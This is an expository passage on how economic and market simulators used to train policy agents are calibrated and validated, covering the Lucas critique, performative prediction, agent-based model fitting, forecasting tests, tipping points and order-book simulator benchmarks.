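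A training environment gets this protection only if its builder solves the model again for each candidate policy. Solving it once, under a standard interest-rate rule, and feeding in the agent's choices as surprises takes less computation. But the simulated households then keep expecting the standard rule however often the agent departs from it, as in the middle column of the table. Solving the model after every update to a neural network may take too much computation, so a builder might do it at intervals or restrict the agent to a small family of rules.

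Even after solving it again, the results depend on the deep parameters. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that microeconomic foundations don't resolve the critique. They focus on a problem of identification, which a simple version of their framework illustrates:

$$\pi_{t+1}=A\pi_t+Bi_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad i_t=F\pi_t$$

Here π is inflation and *i* the interest rate, both measured from their long-run levels, and *F* is the strength of the central bank's response. If the bank always follows its rule, only the sum *A* + *BF* can be estimated from the data. Suppose *F* is 1.5 and the sum is 0.6. Then *A* could be 1.2 with *B* at −0.4, or 0.9 with *B* at −0.2, and both versions would fit the past equally well. If the bank weakens its response to 0.5, inflation shocks never fade in the first version, while in the second they shrink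 by a fifth each period.

Chatelain and Ralf think Lucas overstated this difficulty by treating it as impossible to overcome. Occasional departures from the rule can separate *A* from *B*, for instance, and control engineers have methods for choosing rules that work across a range of parameter values. On this view, economists who build a simulator should focus on measuring how the economy responds to interest rates, because deriving the simulator's equations from optimizing households doesn't supply that measurement.

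Others doubt that the deep parameters stay fixed when policy changes. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) objects to models that treat one optimal plan as the combined plans of many separate people. Suppose half the households spend all of every extra euro and the other half spend 5 cents of it. A rebate split evenly between the groups raises spending by 52.5% of its value. If the first group gets 80% of the money, spending rises by 81% of the rebate's value. An economist who models a single average household would have to change that household's tastes to match the difference, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

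In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez fitted a DSGE model to US data, letting its parameters vary over time. They found that the parameters for how often firms and workers reset prices and wages changed along with inflation. Many DSGE models treat these parameters as constants, and a simulator that does so will mispredict the effects of economic policies that change inflation a lot.

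### How much the critique matters in practice

The critique concerns the direction of an error and gives little indication of its size. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), Rudebusch asked why statistical tests often found no break in equations that ignored expectations, even though US central bankers had apparently changed their behavior over several decades. Using models with forward-looking households and firms, Rudebusch showed that these shifts were small enough for the equations to change only slightly. A simulator with fixed behavior may therefore be adequate for comparing interest-rate rules close to those already in use.

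Xu measured the error in artificial economies, where the right answer is known. After training neural networks to predict the next quarter from data that a DSGE model had generated under one rule, Xu changed the rule. All errors are relative to each variable's normal variation. When the central bank doubled its response to inflation, the error was about 0.2. In a simpler economy with a new government spending rule, it was between 0.7 and 2.9, compared with at most 0.08 under the old rule. Three further changes (higher unemployment benefits, a carbon tax, and lower entry costs for new firms) produced errors from 3.3 to 18.9.

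The large errors occurred where the new rule moved the economy to conditions absent from the networks' training data. Cheaper entry raised the number of firms from 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units, whereas the stricter central bank kept the economy within a narrower part of its usual range. When Xu trained the same networks on data covering many rules, including the range used in the test, they did not have to extrapolate, and the large errors fell by factors of 10 to 280. The experiment also uses the DSGE model in place of the real economy and assumes that the model's deep parameters are fixed, so it can't test whether real ones stay fixed.

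Together these results suggest that the danger grows with the distance between the new policy and past practice, which training tends to increase.

### Agents that learn

A builder can let the simulated people learn how to respond, instead of writing down their responses or solving for them. Brusatin and colleagues did this for firms. Their economy has 1,000 workers, 20 makers of machinery, one bank and 100 firms that sell consumer goods. They replaced between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms with reinforcement learners. Each learner observes how its price compares with the market average and how its output compares with demand, then adjusts its price and output. Its reward is its inflation-adjusted profit, or −100 if its assets run out. Training took 100 episodes of 5,000 periods each, with 20 more episodes for testing.

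A single learner's behavior depended on how many shops each customer visited. When customers visited only two, the learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices, since many customers had nowhere else to go. When they visited five, it kept its price just below its competitors' and sold far more. In both cases it earned more than the firms with fixed rules. This illustrates Lucas's point about decision rules, because an economist who had estimated the learner's pricing in the first market would have predicted the wrong behavior in the second.

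Learning firms also raised the economy's average output, however many of them there were. After a sudden 30% rise in households' propensity to consume, economies with learning firms met the demand sooner and with less inflation. But undercutting bankrupted more of the rule-following firms and made output less stable. So an agent trained to stabilize this economy would face a different task depending on how many of its firms can learn.

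How the agents learn also matters. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, simulated ten years of an ABIDES-Economist-type economy with two households, two firms, a central bank and a government. In one version, all the agents learned at the same time, each treating the others as part of its environment. The other version used policy space response oracles (PSRO), which keep a growing list of policies for each agent. In each round, PSRO finds a Nash equilibrium among the listed policies, a combination from which no agent gains by switching alone. It then trains a new policy for each agent against the others' equilibrium behavior and adds it to that agent's list.

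Both versions of the economy had the same accounting rules and reward formulas, but the agents behaved differently. The two households worked similar hours with simultaneous learning, while with PSRO the less skilled household worked longer and the government collected about as much tax at lower rates. Average inflation was on target in both versions, though simultaneous learning produced some quarters with very high inflation. The agents had less to gain from switching policies under PSRO, but Dwarakanath and colleagues tested only switches to policies that one of the two methods had found. A better policy that neither method found could mean that the agents were not in equilibrium.

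The households' learning algorithm is therefore part of the simulator used to train a tax authority. It influences how many hours households work at a given tax rate, and so the reward the authority receives for setting that rate. Both sets of agents respond to incentives, so choosing between the algorithms would require data on real households.

Agents that respond to incentives may not respond as people do. The firms in Brusatin and colleagues' experiment trained for 500,000 periods and could go bankrupt repeatedly, while a real owner has a few decades and often one firm. Learning agents also pursue the reward formula they are given, which omits habits, fairness and fear of losing a job unless the builder adds them. The households in Dwarakanath and colleagues' model receive no announcements, so they can't tell a temporary tax cut from a permanent one, and their response depends on the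 mix of the two they saw in training. If the builder stops the households' learning before the government starts to learn, the households again follow a fixed rule.

According to NTU Singapore, Sargent argued that agents that learn from experience tend to reach a self-confirming equilibrium rather than rational expectations. In this equilibrium, their beliefs are right about events they see often but may be wrong about rare ones. People can also be wrong about rare events, but a simulated household's errors depend on what happened during its training. Experiments with human participants, like those run for the AI Economist, a tax simulator with learning taxpayers, can show whether people and simulated agents respond similarly.

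### Models that change what they describe

If people adapt to a policy, a natural remedy is to refit the simulator after each deployment and train again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyzed this loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020), for any model whose use changes the data it is meant to fit. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be its loss. The quantity that matters is

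$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal θ minimizes this, including the effect of θ on the data. A performatively stable θ is the best choice for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move when θ moves, β limits how much the slope of the loss changes with the data, and γ is the loss's smallest curvature.

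The inflation example fits this framework if θ is the inflation rate, the data are people's expectations, and the loss is the negative of the reward. Expectations eventually move one for one with inflation, so ε is 1. The other constants are γ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so γ/β is 1.4 and the condition holds. Retraining therefore converges, but to a bad result, 7% inflation. With expectations at 2%, the agent chooses 3.43%. People come to expect that, the builder refits the simulator, and the agent chooses 4.45%. The next round gives 5.18%, and inflation keeps rising toward 7%.

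When inflation is 7%, people expect 7%, unemployment is 5%, and the reward is −3.5, as the simulator predicts. Because the refitted simulator holds expectations at 7%, it predicts that a cut to 2% would raise unemployment to 7.5% and lower the reward to −12.25, so the agent has no reason to try it. Yet a central bank that kept inflation at 2% until people expected it would earn −1. The 7% outcome is stable even though 2% is optimal, but the bank can't learn this from its data, just as the shop's records didn't show the profit from large orders.

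Cong (2026), in *AI for Finance*, proposes an equilibrium concept for simulators with learned parts, which he calls data-driven generative equilibrium. A frozen simulator keeps the parameters θ that it learned from past data. To evaluate an intervention *i*, such as a new lending rule, Cong looks instead for parameters that reproduce themselves. In simplified notation,

$$\theta^{*}=L\big(D(\theta^{*};i)\big)$$

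where *D* is the data that the economy generates under the intervention, once behavior and beliefs have adjusted, and *L* is the procedure that learns parameters from data. Han and colleagues warn that even a simulator high on their ladder of capabilities can fail this test if its builders don't refit the learned parts to data from the what-if scenario itself.

Cong's example is online lending, where lenders used the writing in loan applications to help judge borrowers' quality. When borrowers began using language models, the texts became more alike and less informative, and lenders' returns fell by 10 to 15%. Lenders recovered part of the loss by relying more on hard facts such as credit records. A simulator would miss the loss if its borrowers didn't adapt, and would overstate it if the borrowers adapted but the lenders didn't.

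The training reward depends on which choices the builder puts inside the equilibrium. If the central bank's rule is the intervention, the builder solves for people's expectations separately under 2% and under 4%, gets −1 and −1.4, and ranks the two correctly. If the central bank is another agent that takes everyone's expectations as given, the consistent solution is 7%. Cong's condition also requires data from an economy under a rule nobody has used yet. Those data must come from simulated people, so the reward still depends on whether they adapt as real people would.

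### Small agents and widely copied policies

Many agents are too small for the Lucas critique to matter much. A vending shop that changes its prices doesn't alter national inflation expectations, and an investor who buys a hundred shares of a large company barely moves the price. A simulator for such an agent can treat the rest of the economy as given, as long as it includes responses from anyone who would notice the agent's actions, such as the shop across the street. A simulator for a central bank or a tax authority can't, because the institution's decisions change how people and firms across the economy behave.

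A trained policy that barely affects prices when one trader uses it can move them substantially when many traders copy it. Suppose a trading policy detects that a share will rise by 10 cents within the hour, and each purchase raises the price by 0.1 cents. One trader with this policy earns 10 cents a share. If 201 traders use it and buy one after another, they earn nothing on average, because the average trader pays 10 cents more than the first. A simulator with a single learning trader would return a reward of 10 cents a share regardless of how many traders would later use the policy.

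Brusatin and colleagues found a similar effect with just three learning firms, only 3% of the sellers in their economy. When customers visited five shops each, one or two learning firms profited from undercutting the market. When three or more shared a single policy, that strategy disappeared. The firms instead produced moderate amounts at roughly the market price, and their average profit dropped sharply. Brusatin and colleagues retrained the policy for each number of firms, so the experiment shows which strategy emerges at each scale, not what the single firm's policy would earn if others copied it unchanged.

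Learners with separate policies did better than those sharing one. Three of them could still undercut the market profitably, and larger numbers split into groups with different strategies, though they could not communicate. Companies that all buy the same trained model are closer to learners sharing a policy. A successful agent may also grow large. A single learning firm among the hundred made total output less stable than in the original model, so even a simulator for one company may need competitors that can respond.

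## Macroeconomic simulators compared with historical data

Most tests of macroeconomic simulators use historical data, because nobody can observe in advance how people will react to an untried economic policy. The builder first chooses parameters that make the simulated economy resemble the real one (calibration), then checks whether the result is accurate enough for its purpose (validation). This is hard for agent-based models because there is usually no formula for the output of a given set of parameters, so the builder has to run the program many times and compare the results with a single real history.

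### Fitting an agent-based model

*A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics* (Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum, 2007) describes a common procedure called indirect calibration. In one of its examples, the builder chooses a stylized fact to reproduce, the Beveridge curve, which is the tendency of unemployment to be low when vacancies are plentiful. The builder writes rules for workers and firms that agree with what economists know about real ones, then runs the model many times at each of many parameter settings and discards the settings whose simulated curve differs from the real one by more than chance would explain. The builder uses the remaining settings to study what produces the curve or to test an economic policy.

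Input validation checks the rules that govern individuals' behavior in a model. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reports that builders of small models test their rules in laboratory experiments, while builders of large ones borrow rules from management research or from studies of individual firms and households. Input validation bears directly on rewards because it concerns how people behave. However, it usually covers behavior under existing policy, and the Lucas critique gives reason to think that behavior may change when policy does. Even with accurate rules for individuals, the simulated economy can be wrong if the program matches buyers and sellers incorrectly.

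Most published models also have to reproduce stylized facts. These include investment that comes in bursts, firm growth rates with fat tails, and the way consumption and investment move with output over the business cycle. In their 2007 guide, Fagiolo and colleagues call this a weak test when the facts are very general, because models with many free parameters can produce a wide range of outputs, and very different models can pass. Many stylized facts also describe only long-run frequencies. A model can produce deep recessions as often as they occur in reality but for the wrong reasons, and it will then mispredict what prevents them.

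The method of simulated moments replaces this pass-or-fail comparison with a distance. The builder chooses some statistics, called moments, such as the average growth rate, its volatility, and the correlation between unemployment and vacancies. A search then looks for the parameters θ that minimize

$$J(\theta)=\big(m-\hat m(\theta)\big)^{\top}W\big(m-\hat m(\theta)\big)$$

where *m* holds the moments of the real data, $\hat m(\theta)$ their averages over simulated runs, and *W* the weight on each. The 2017 survey by Fagiolo and colleagues lists three drawbacks. The search can usually find the minimum only approximately, every candidate θ requires many runs, and the choice of moments is arbitrary but affects the answer. If none of the chosen moments concerns taxes, the model's response to a tax change is a by-product of fitting other things.

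Bayesian estimation starts from a prior distribution over the parameters and updates it using the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values. This method can use all the information in the data instead of a few moments. But when the data contain little information about a parameter, the estimate mostly reflects the prior. Agent-based models rarely have a formula for the likelihood either, so builders approximate it with simulations.

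Likelihood-free methods draw many settings and keep those whose runs come close to the data. The 2007 guide covers a related procedure by Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner, which scores each setting by the share of its simulated histories that are compatible with the real one and keeps every setting with a positive score. A builder can use this to check rewards by comparing two tax rules under all the settings kept and seeing whether their ranking holds. But Fagiolo and colleagues warn that if all the candidates are seriously wrong, likelihood-based selection can still give bad results. It may favor a candidate for matching features of the data that don't matter to the decision.

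The choice of closeness measure also matters. The 2017 survey reports a test in which one of nine simple statistical processes generated the data and several measures were used to identify which one. A measure based on the patterns of ups and downs in the series identified the right process 88% of the time, compared with 55% for mean squared error and 22% for a comparison of variances. The true process was always among the candidates, which is not the case for a real economy.

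### Models that fit the same data and disagree

Even with an ideal measure and unlimited computing, several models may fit the data equally well, as the two demand rules did for the shop. Suppose a recession leaves unemployment five percentage points above normal, and a fifth of the excess disappears every quarter. The excess therefore runs 5, 4, 3.2, 2.56 and so on. Three models reproduce this series exactly:

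- In model A, a quarter of the unemployed look for work each quarter, and 80% of those who look find it.
- In model B, 80% look and a quarter of them succeed.
- In model C, firms rehire only as orders return, so the number of new jobs doesn't depend on how many people look.

The government considers a program that gets all the unemployed to look for work. The reward is the negative of total excess unemployment over the slump, measured in percentage-point-quarters, minus 8 for the program's cost.

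| Model | Share finding work each quarter, with the program | Reward without the program | Reward with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −25 | −14.25 |
| B | 25% | −25 | −28 |
| C | 20% | −25 | −33 |

An agent trained in model A would adopt the program, and one trained in B or C would reject it. More unemployment figures wouldn't help to choose between the models unless someone tried the program. Asking the unemployed whether they looked for work would distinguish A from B, and figures on vacancies might show whether C is right. Matching more kinds of data, especially data on individuals, is therefore more useful than matching one aggregate series more closely.

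Di Molfetta (2016), in *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models*, sets out four forms of this identification problem, following the economists Fabio Canova and Luca Sala. Different parameter settings, or different models, may produce the same data, as A and C do. A parameter may have no effect on the quantity the builder compares with the data. Two parameters may matter only in combination, as with the share who look and the share who succeed in A and B. Changing a parameter may also affect the fit so little that the data barely constrain that parameter. Di Molfetta notes that better data can help with this last problem, while the others come from the model itself.

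### One short history

Estimation from a single history relies on ergodicity, the property that an average over one very long history equals the average across many parallel ones. A simulator can produce parallel histories, but the real economy has only one. Schwartz and Kirstein (2022), in *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia*, examined how long a single history has to be. They ran two well-known models of financial markets and tracked how quickly the usual moments converged. Most moments took too long to converge for this to be feasible. They also found that a good mix of longer runs and more runs made estimation more reliable. This improves the simulated side of the comparison but does not lengthen the real record.

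Their models are financial, but macroeconomic records are even shorter. Suppose that 90% of any deviation in unemployment from its long-run average carries over to the next quarter. Sixty years of data contain 240 quarterly figures, but these give an estimate of the average only about as precise as 13 independent observations would. The correct setting may therefore miss the sample average by a moderate amount while a wrong one matches it exactly.

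A short record may also contain only some of the conditions an economy can produce. The same economic structure might generate full employment in one period and depression or high inflation in another. In their 2007 guide, Fagiolo and colleagues point out that a builder can reject a true model by comparing the wrong stretch of simulated history with the data.

### Forecasts for Austria and the rest of the EU

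Forecasting is a stricter test than fitting, because the builder can't adjust the model to the data it will be tested on. Agent-based modelers long avoided it. In 2007, Fagiolo and colleagues knew of no agent-based model of technological change and business cycles that tried to predict GDP outside the data used to build it. Sebastian Poledna and three coauthors changed this with a model of Austria, published in 2023. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's short-term forecasts were competitive with those of DSGE models and vector autoregressions, which predict each of several series from the recent values of all of them. Poledna also co-wrote BeforeIT.jl, the free software that now implements the model.

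The model is initialized from national accounts, business statistics, and input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It starts with exactly the GDP, spending components and industry sizes of the chosen quarter. Firms and households then predict growth and inflation with a first-order autoregression, AR(1), which extrapolates a series from its latest value. Buyers search for sellers, firms hire and borrow, and the program adds up the results. The simulation of Austria has about 8 million agents at full scale, or 8,000 at a scale of 1 to 1,000. BeforeIT.jl runs the full-scale version about 43 times faster than the original code, and the smaller one about 20 times faster. This would help with training, because the agent being trained may need thousands of episodes.

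The Bank of Canada built CANVAS, its own version of the Austrian model, and has used it to analyze monetary policy. In CANVAS, firms also adjust prices to excess demand, and the central bank re-estimates its interest-rate rule at every step. Other researchers have applied the Austrian model to the pandemic, floods, migration and the inflation of 2021 to 2023.

A 2026 version of the BeforeIT.jl paper includes a broader test. The software starts forecasts in every quarter from 2010 to 2019 and can score them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 quarters ahead by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Meligrana and colleagues report results at four quarters for many EU countries, comparing the agent-based model with an autoregression fitted to each series separately. The agent-based model predicted investment clearly better in several countries,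 including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression tended to predict GDP and inflation better in many countries. This test used a variant whose agents extrapolate growth rates instead of levels, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the 2023 original.

Twelve quarters is also short compared with a training episode, which may last decades. Meligrana and colleagues had to change their version of CANVAS to let its paths settle over about 100 steps. They allowed only a fraction of firms, typically 25%, to change prices in each step, and they smoothed inflation expectations. Accuracy at four quarters is weak evidence of accuracy at the end of a 25-year episode, because small errors in each step can accumulate.

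### What a good forecast shows about untried actions

The autoregression that did well on GDP contains no households, firms or taxes. Its forecast is the same whether the government plans to halve income tax or double it, so it can't rank the two plans. A model can therefore forecast accurately without representing the effects of policy. An agent-based model may likewise forecast well because its agents extrapolate recent trends. In the Austrian model, government consumption and foreign trade are also extrapolated this way.

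Inaccurate forecasts don't always mean bad rewards. If an unforeseen export boom adds two percentage points to growth whether or not the government cuts taxes, it makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change which option is better.

Forecasts are a better test of a simulator when the policy instrument that the agent will control changed during the forecast period, and when the builder feeds those changes into the simulator. There were few such changes in interest rates in the 2010s. The European Central Bank's main rate never exceeded 1.5% and was near zero for much of the decade, so a simulator could predict the whole decade well and still be wrong about the effect of a 4% rate. Accurate forecasts under past economic policy are some evidence that a simulator is right about small departures from that policy, because one with badly wrong short-run dynamics would probably forecast poorly, but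 they are weak evidence about actions outside the range in the data.

A demonstration in BeforeIT.jl illustrates what an optimizer can find outside that range. To test a fast method for computing gradients, Meligrana and colleagues let a search change 17 parameters of the Austrian model to maximize GDP growth. After 50 rounds, simulated GDP grew by about 122% in a single quarter, which is impossible in a real economy but was allowed by the program. The test exaggerates the danger for a trained government, because the search could also change household behavior and set each parameter anywhere between 0 and 1. Still, the model's original version forecast about as well as its established rivals, and nothing in its forecasting record suggested that this result was possible.

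### Tipping points

In some models, going even slightly outside the historical range changes the whole economy. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues studied one such model, Mark I+, in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013). Firms in Mark I+ borrow when they can't cover their wages, and the bank charges indebted firms more than the baseline interest rate. Firms borrow all they need at rates below 5%, less as the rate rises from 5% to 10%, and nothing above 10%. A firm that borrows too little must hire fewer workers or fire some, and people without wages buy less from other firms. Unemployment stays low when the baseline rate is below 2.1%, but above that, production collapses and in the long run practically everyone is unemployed.

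If a simulator of this kind put the threshold at 2.5% when the true figure was 2.1%, a central bank agent trained in it might settle on a rate of 2.3%, earn high rewards, and then cause a depression in the real economy. Data from years with rates below 2% might not reveal the error. Such a model can also take a very long time to reach its long-run state. To measure unemployment near the threshold, Gualdi and colleagues discarded the first 50,000 steps of each run, which is 12,500 years if a step is a quarter.

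They then reduced the model to a simpler one, Mark-0, and found that the collapse comes from firms cutting jobs much faster than they add them. If hiring is fast enough, the outcome depends on how much debt firms may carry relative to their wage bill. A high limit gives full employment, a low one gives lasting unemployment as firms keep going bankrupt, and a medium one gives high employment with recurring crises that start without any outside shock.

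*Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2015) adds a central bank to Mark-0. The bank follows a Taylor rule, raising its interest rate when inflation or employment is above target. In one experiment, unemployment was about 33% without intervention, and the bank's target was 5%. With both response coefficients at 0.5, the rule brought unemployment down to about 7% and inflation to its target, but with both at 1, the economy went into violent cycles. An agent that learned from the first result that stronger responses work better could easily raise the coefficients enough to cause these cycles.

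The 2013 paper restricts its claims to the models it studies. In 2015, Gualdi and colleagues argued that the existence of separate regimes is robust, since it survived many changes to the rules, but that the exact coefficients at which instability begins may not be. A reward depends on those exact values. The rules also affect how abruptly instability begins. When indebted firms became more cautious about hiring and quicker to fire, partial unemployment rose gradually instead of jumping suddenly to total unemployment. A builder who has not measured how real firms react to debt can't tell whether an agent should expect a sudden or a gradual change.

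### Sensitivity and noise in the Keynes+Schumpeter model

Mark-0 is small enough for its regimes to be mapped. For richer models, builders can at least measure how much each parameter matters. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a widely used model that combines innovating firms with business cycles driven by demand. The researchers varied 12 parameters one at a time, with six values each. Their software kept adding runs until the estimate was precise enough, for example to within half a percentage point for unemployment.

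The tax rate and the rule limiting bank credit both strongly affected unemployment. For each, all 15 pairs of values led to clearly different unemployment at the last step measured. The parameters that govern how firms switch between forecasting methods had almost no effect, with at most 3 of 15 pairs distinguishable, so they are hard to calibrate from unemployment data. This isn't a problem while the parameters have little effect, but firms' forecasts may start to matter under an unfamiliar economic policy. Blando and colleagues also note that changing one parameter at a time misses effects that appear only when several change together.

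In this model, higher taxes raised unemployment and lowered growth, so an agent rewarded for employment would probably learn to abolish the tax. That result would be about the simulator rather than a real economy, because the model's baseline parameters come from an earlier study rather than a fit to data.

Reaching the required precision took an average of about 1,450 to 14,000 runs, depending on the parameter and the outcome. Exploratory studies often use 50 or 100. With 100 runs, the margins of error would be roughly 4 to 12 times as wide as required. GRPO would often reward the luckier run instead of the better policy unless its groups of runs were very large or the policies very different. Averaging over many updates reduces this noise, but verifying a small difference between two finished policies takes thousands of runs.

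### Checks against measured effects

The most relevant historical evidence for training is the measured effect of a change in economic policy. This effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events. One method uses identified policy shocks, such as interest-rate changes that were not a reaction to the state of the economy. Researchers estimate how output and prices responded to a shock and compare this with how they respond to the same shock in the simulator.

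In 2015, Gualdi and colleagues made a rough comparison between the Mark-0 model and published estimates from real data. When they cut the model's interest rate from 2% to 1.8%, output rose gradually, peaked and fell back, much as in those estimates. They did not try to match the timing or size of this response, though an agent would need both to decide how far to cut the rate.

Guerini and Moneta, in *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, compare many causal relations at once. They fit one vector autoregression to the real data and another to the simulated data. They then use a search algorithm to infer which variables influence which from the parts of the data that the autoregressions can't predict, and count how many of the inferred relations agree. The 2017 survey by Fagiolo and colleagues reports the results for a version of the Keynes+Schumpeter model against US data from 1959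 to 2014. Depending on the estimation method, the model reproduced the sign of 65 to 80% of the relations, and both the sign and the approximate size of 59 to 73%.

This is better than guessing, which would get about half the signs right, and it is closer to what a reward requires than matching volatilities. But a substantial minority of relations were wrong, and one of them might involve the measure that an agent controls. The causal relations inferred from the real data may also be wrong. One of the algorithms assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. This assumption fails when a central bank raises rates because it expects inflation, and the rate rises may then look like a cause of the inflation that follows.

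Natural experiments avoid much of this difficulty, because chance or an administrative rule decides who is affected. In 2001 the US government mailed tax rebates over several weeks, in an order that depended on a digit of each taxpayer's Social Security number. Households that received the money early were therefore similar to those that received it late. *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001* (Johnson, Parker and Souleles, 2006) compared the two groups' spending and found that households spent 20 to 40% of the rebate on nondurable goods during the three-month period in which it arrived.

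A builder can repeat this in a simulator by giving some households a rebate one quarter earlier than others and comparing their spending. The forward-looking household from the earlier Lucas critique example, which spends only €5 of a one-time €100, would fail the test because real households spent far more. A household that spends a fixed 30% of any extra income would pass, even though it would wrongly respond the same way to a permanent tax cut. A second test, based on a measured episode with a lasting tax change, could expose that error.

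The rebate study also leaves out economy-wide effects. If the extra spending raised prices or created jobs, it affected early and late recipients alike, so comparing the two groups can't measure those changes. The simulator has to generate these effects from its own rules, and they may be large when a government agent changes taxes for the whole population.

A stricter version of the test calibrates the simulator on some measured episodes and holds back the rest. The builder then simulates a held-back change and compares its predicted effect with the measured one, in addition to checking the predicted path of the economy. EconGym found that suitable episodes are scarce. None exist for a pension rule or tax that no country has tried.

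## Realism tests of market, business and language-model simulators

Market and business simulators can be tested against far more data than simulators of national economies, because a stock exchange records every order and an online marketplace records every sale, while national economies provide few measured episodes. But these records mostly show what happened under the prices and orders that occurred, and a training reward depends on what would happen after the agent's own actions.

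### Why recorded markets can't respond

Suppose the cheapest offers to sell a share in an order book are 100 shares at €10.01, 200 at €10.02 and 500 at €10.03. These are limit orders, which set the worst price their owners will accept and stay in the book until someone matches them. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. A market order to buy 400 shares uses up the first two offers and part of the third, at an average price of €10.02, and leaves €10.03 as the cheapest offer. Other traders then react. Some raise their prices because they suspect a large buyer, and others place new offers at the old prices. The resulting price change is called market impact.

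The simplest trading simulator replays a recorded day. After the agent buys, the next recorded message arrives unchanged, and shares are soon on offer at €10.01 again. An agent could buy 100 shares every second without raising the price. Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues concluded in *Get Real* (2019) that replay is therefore not enough for testing or building trading strategies. Some researchers defend replay for small orders placed far apart, but training on it rewards large and frequent orders, because they cost nothing extra.

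Interactive simulators such as ABIDES replace the recording with simulated traders who can respond to the agent. They can also simulate rule changes that no recording contains. For example, Vyetrenko and colleagues describe simulations in which Nasdaq researchers reduced the smallest allowed price step. Under some assumptions about traders, the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) widened, although one would expect it to narrow. The credibility of such a result depends on how closely the simulated traders resemble real ones.

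### Matching the statistics of real trading

*Get Real* collects statistics that a realistic market should reproduce. Returns should have fat tails, large price moves should come in clusters, and past returns should barely predict the direction of later ones. Trading should be heaviest near the opening and the close. Other statistics cover order sizes, cancellation times, correlations between assets, and how far prices move when buyers outnumber sellers.

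Vyetrenko and colleagues applied some of these tests to two ABIDES markets. One contained 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, who have a noisy estimate of the share's true value but ignore the order book. The other mixed 50 such traders with 25 who learn from recent orders which prices are likely to be accepted, 24 who follow price trends, and one market maker, who continually offers to both buy and sell. The real data came from 50 randomly chosen US stocks for each trading day of 2011 and from a month of orders for JPMorgan shares.

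Both markets produced fat-tailed returns, and the mixed market came closer to the real distribution. But in both, returns were correlated over time in ways that real returns were not. The mixed market was also quietest at the opening and close, when real trading is busiest. The correlation error matters most for training, because an agent can learn to predict price moves from earlier ones and earn rewards for trades that would not be profitable in a real market.

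Passing these tests doesn't show that the simulated traders behave like people. Earlier research cited in *Get Real* found that traders who place orders at random can reproduce fat tails, realistic spreads and market impact. Those statistics may come from the exchange's matching rules, so they are weak evidence of how traders would respond to an unusual agent. The catalog includes market impact, but the experiments measured only returns and order flow.

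Newer simulators learn from recorded orders instead of using scripted traders. A neural network generates the next message to the exchange from the preceding ones, much as a language model generates text. Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *LOB-Bench*, built a standard set of tests for such generators. They compute statistics such as the spread, the waiting time between messages and the volume on offer, then compare their distributions in real and generated data. One of their distance measures is

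$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_b |p_b-\hat p_b|$$

where $p_b$ and $\hat p_b$ are the shares of real and generated values that fall in range *b*. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The benchmark also compares distributions under particular conditions, such as the spread at a given hour, because errors at different hours can cancel in the overall figures.

Of the five models tested, a generator with 35 million parameters called LOBS5 came closest to real trading in Alphabet shares. Nagy and colleagues trained another network to tell real message sequences from generated ones, and it scored 0.83 on LOBS5's sequences, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored about 1 on sequences from a classic statistical model. The generator networks' errors also grew as they produced more messages, since each message becomes input for the next. A generator that looks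 realistic for a few hundred messages may therefore be unrealistic by the end of a training episode.

One test in *LOB-Bench* measures the average price change up to 200 steps after each type of order or cancellation, in real and generated data. The average gap between the two was 2.45 ticks (the smallest price increments) for LOBS5 and 126 for a larger network. However, these averages combine an order's effect on the price with the effect of whatever prompted the order. If traders buy because good news is arriving, the price would have risen without their orders. Testing the response to an agent requires inserting an order that could not be predicted from the simulated market's earlier activity.

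### Does the price react to a large order?

Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, ran that test. Institutions usually split a large purchase into many small orders, and studies of such purchases in several kinds of market have found a regularity called the square-root law:

$$I=\sigma Y\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \beta\approx 0.5$$

Here *I* is the price change, σ the daily volatility, *Q* the size of the whole purchase, *V* the day's trading volume, and *Y* a constant of about 0.5. With a volatility of 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.1%. Buying four times as much only doubles the rise, to about 0.2%. After the buyer stops, the rise shrinks to about two-thirds of its peak within one to two times the duration of the purchase, and to about half within ten times the duration.

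The researchers inserted 100 small buy orders, one after another, into markets generated by five neural networks for five Nasdaq stocks. They repeated each experiment with sell orders and took half the difference between the two price changes, which cancels any drift unrelated to the orders. They also ran a "blind" version, in which the exchange program executed the orders but did not pass them to the network. Comparing the results with and without this blinding separates the simulated traders' reaction from the mechanical effect of using up offers.

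The networks reacted, even though they had learned only to predict the next part of a message. In all 25 combinations of network and stock, the peak price change was at least three times as large as in the blind version. A replay of the real data showed no impact law.

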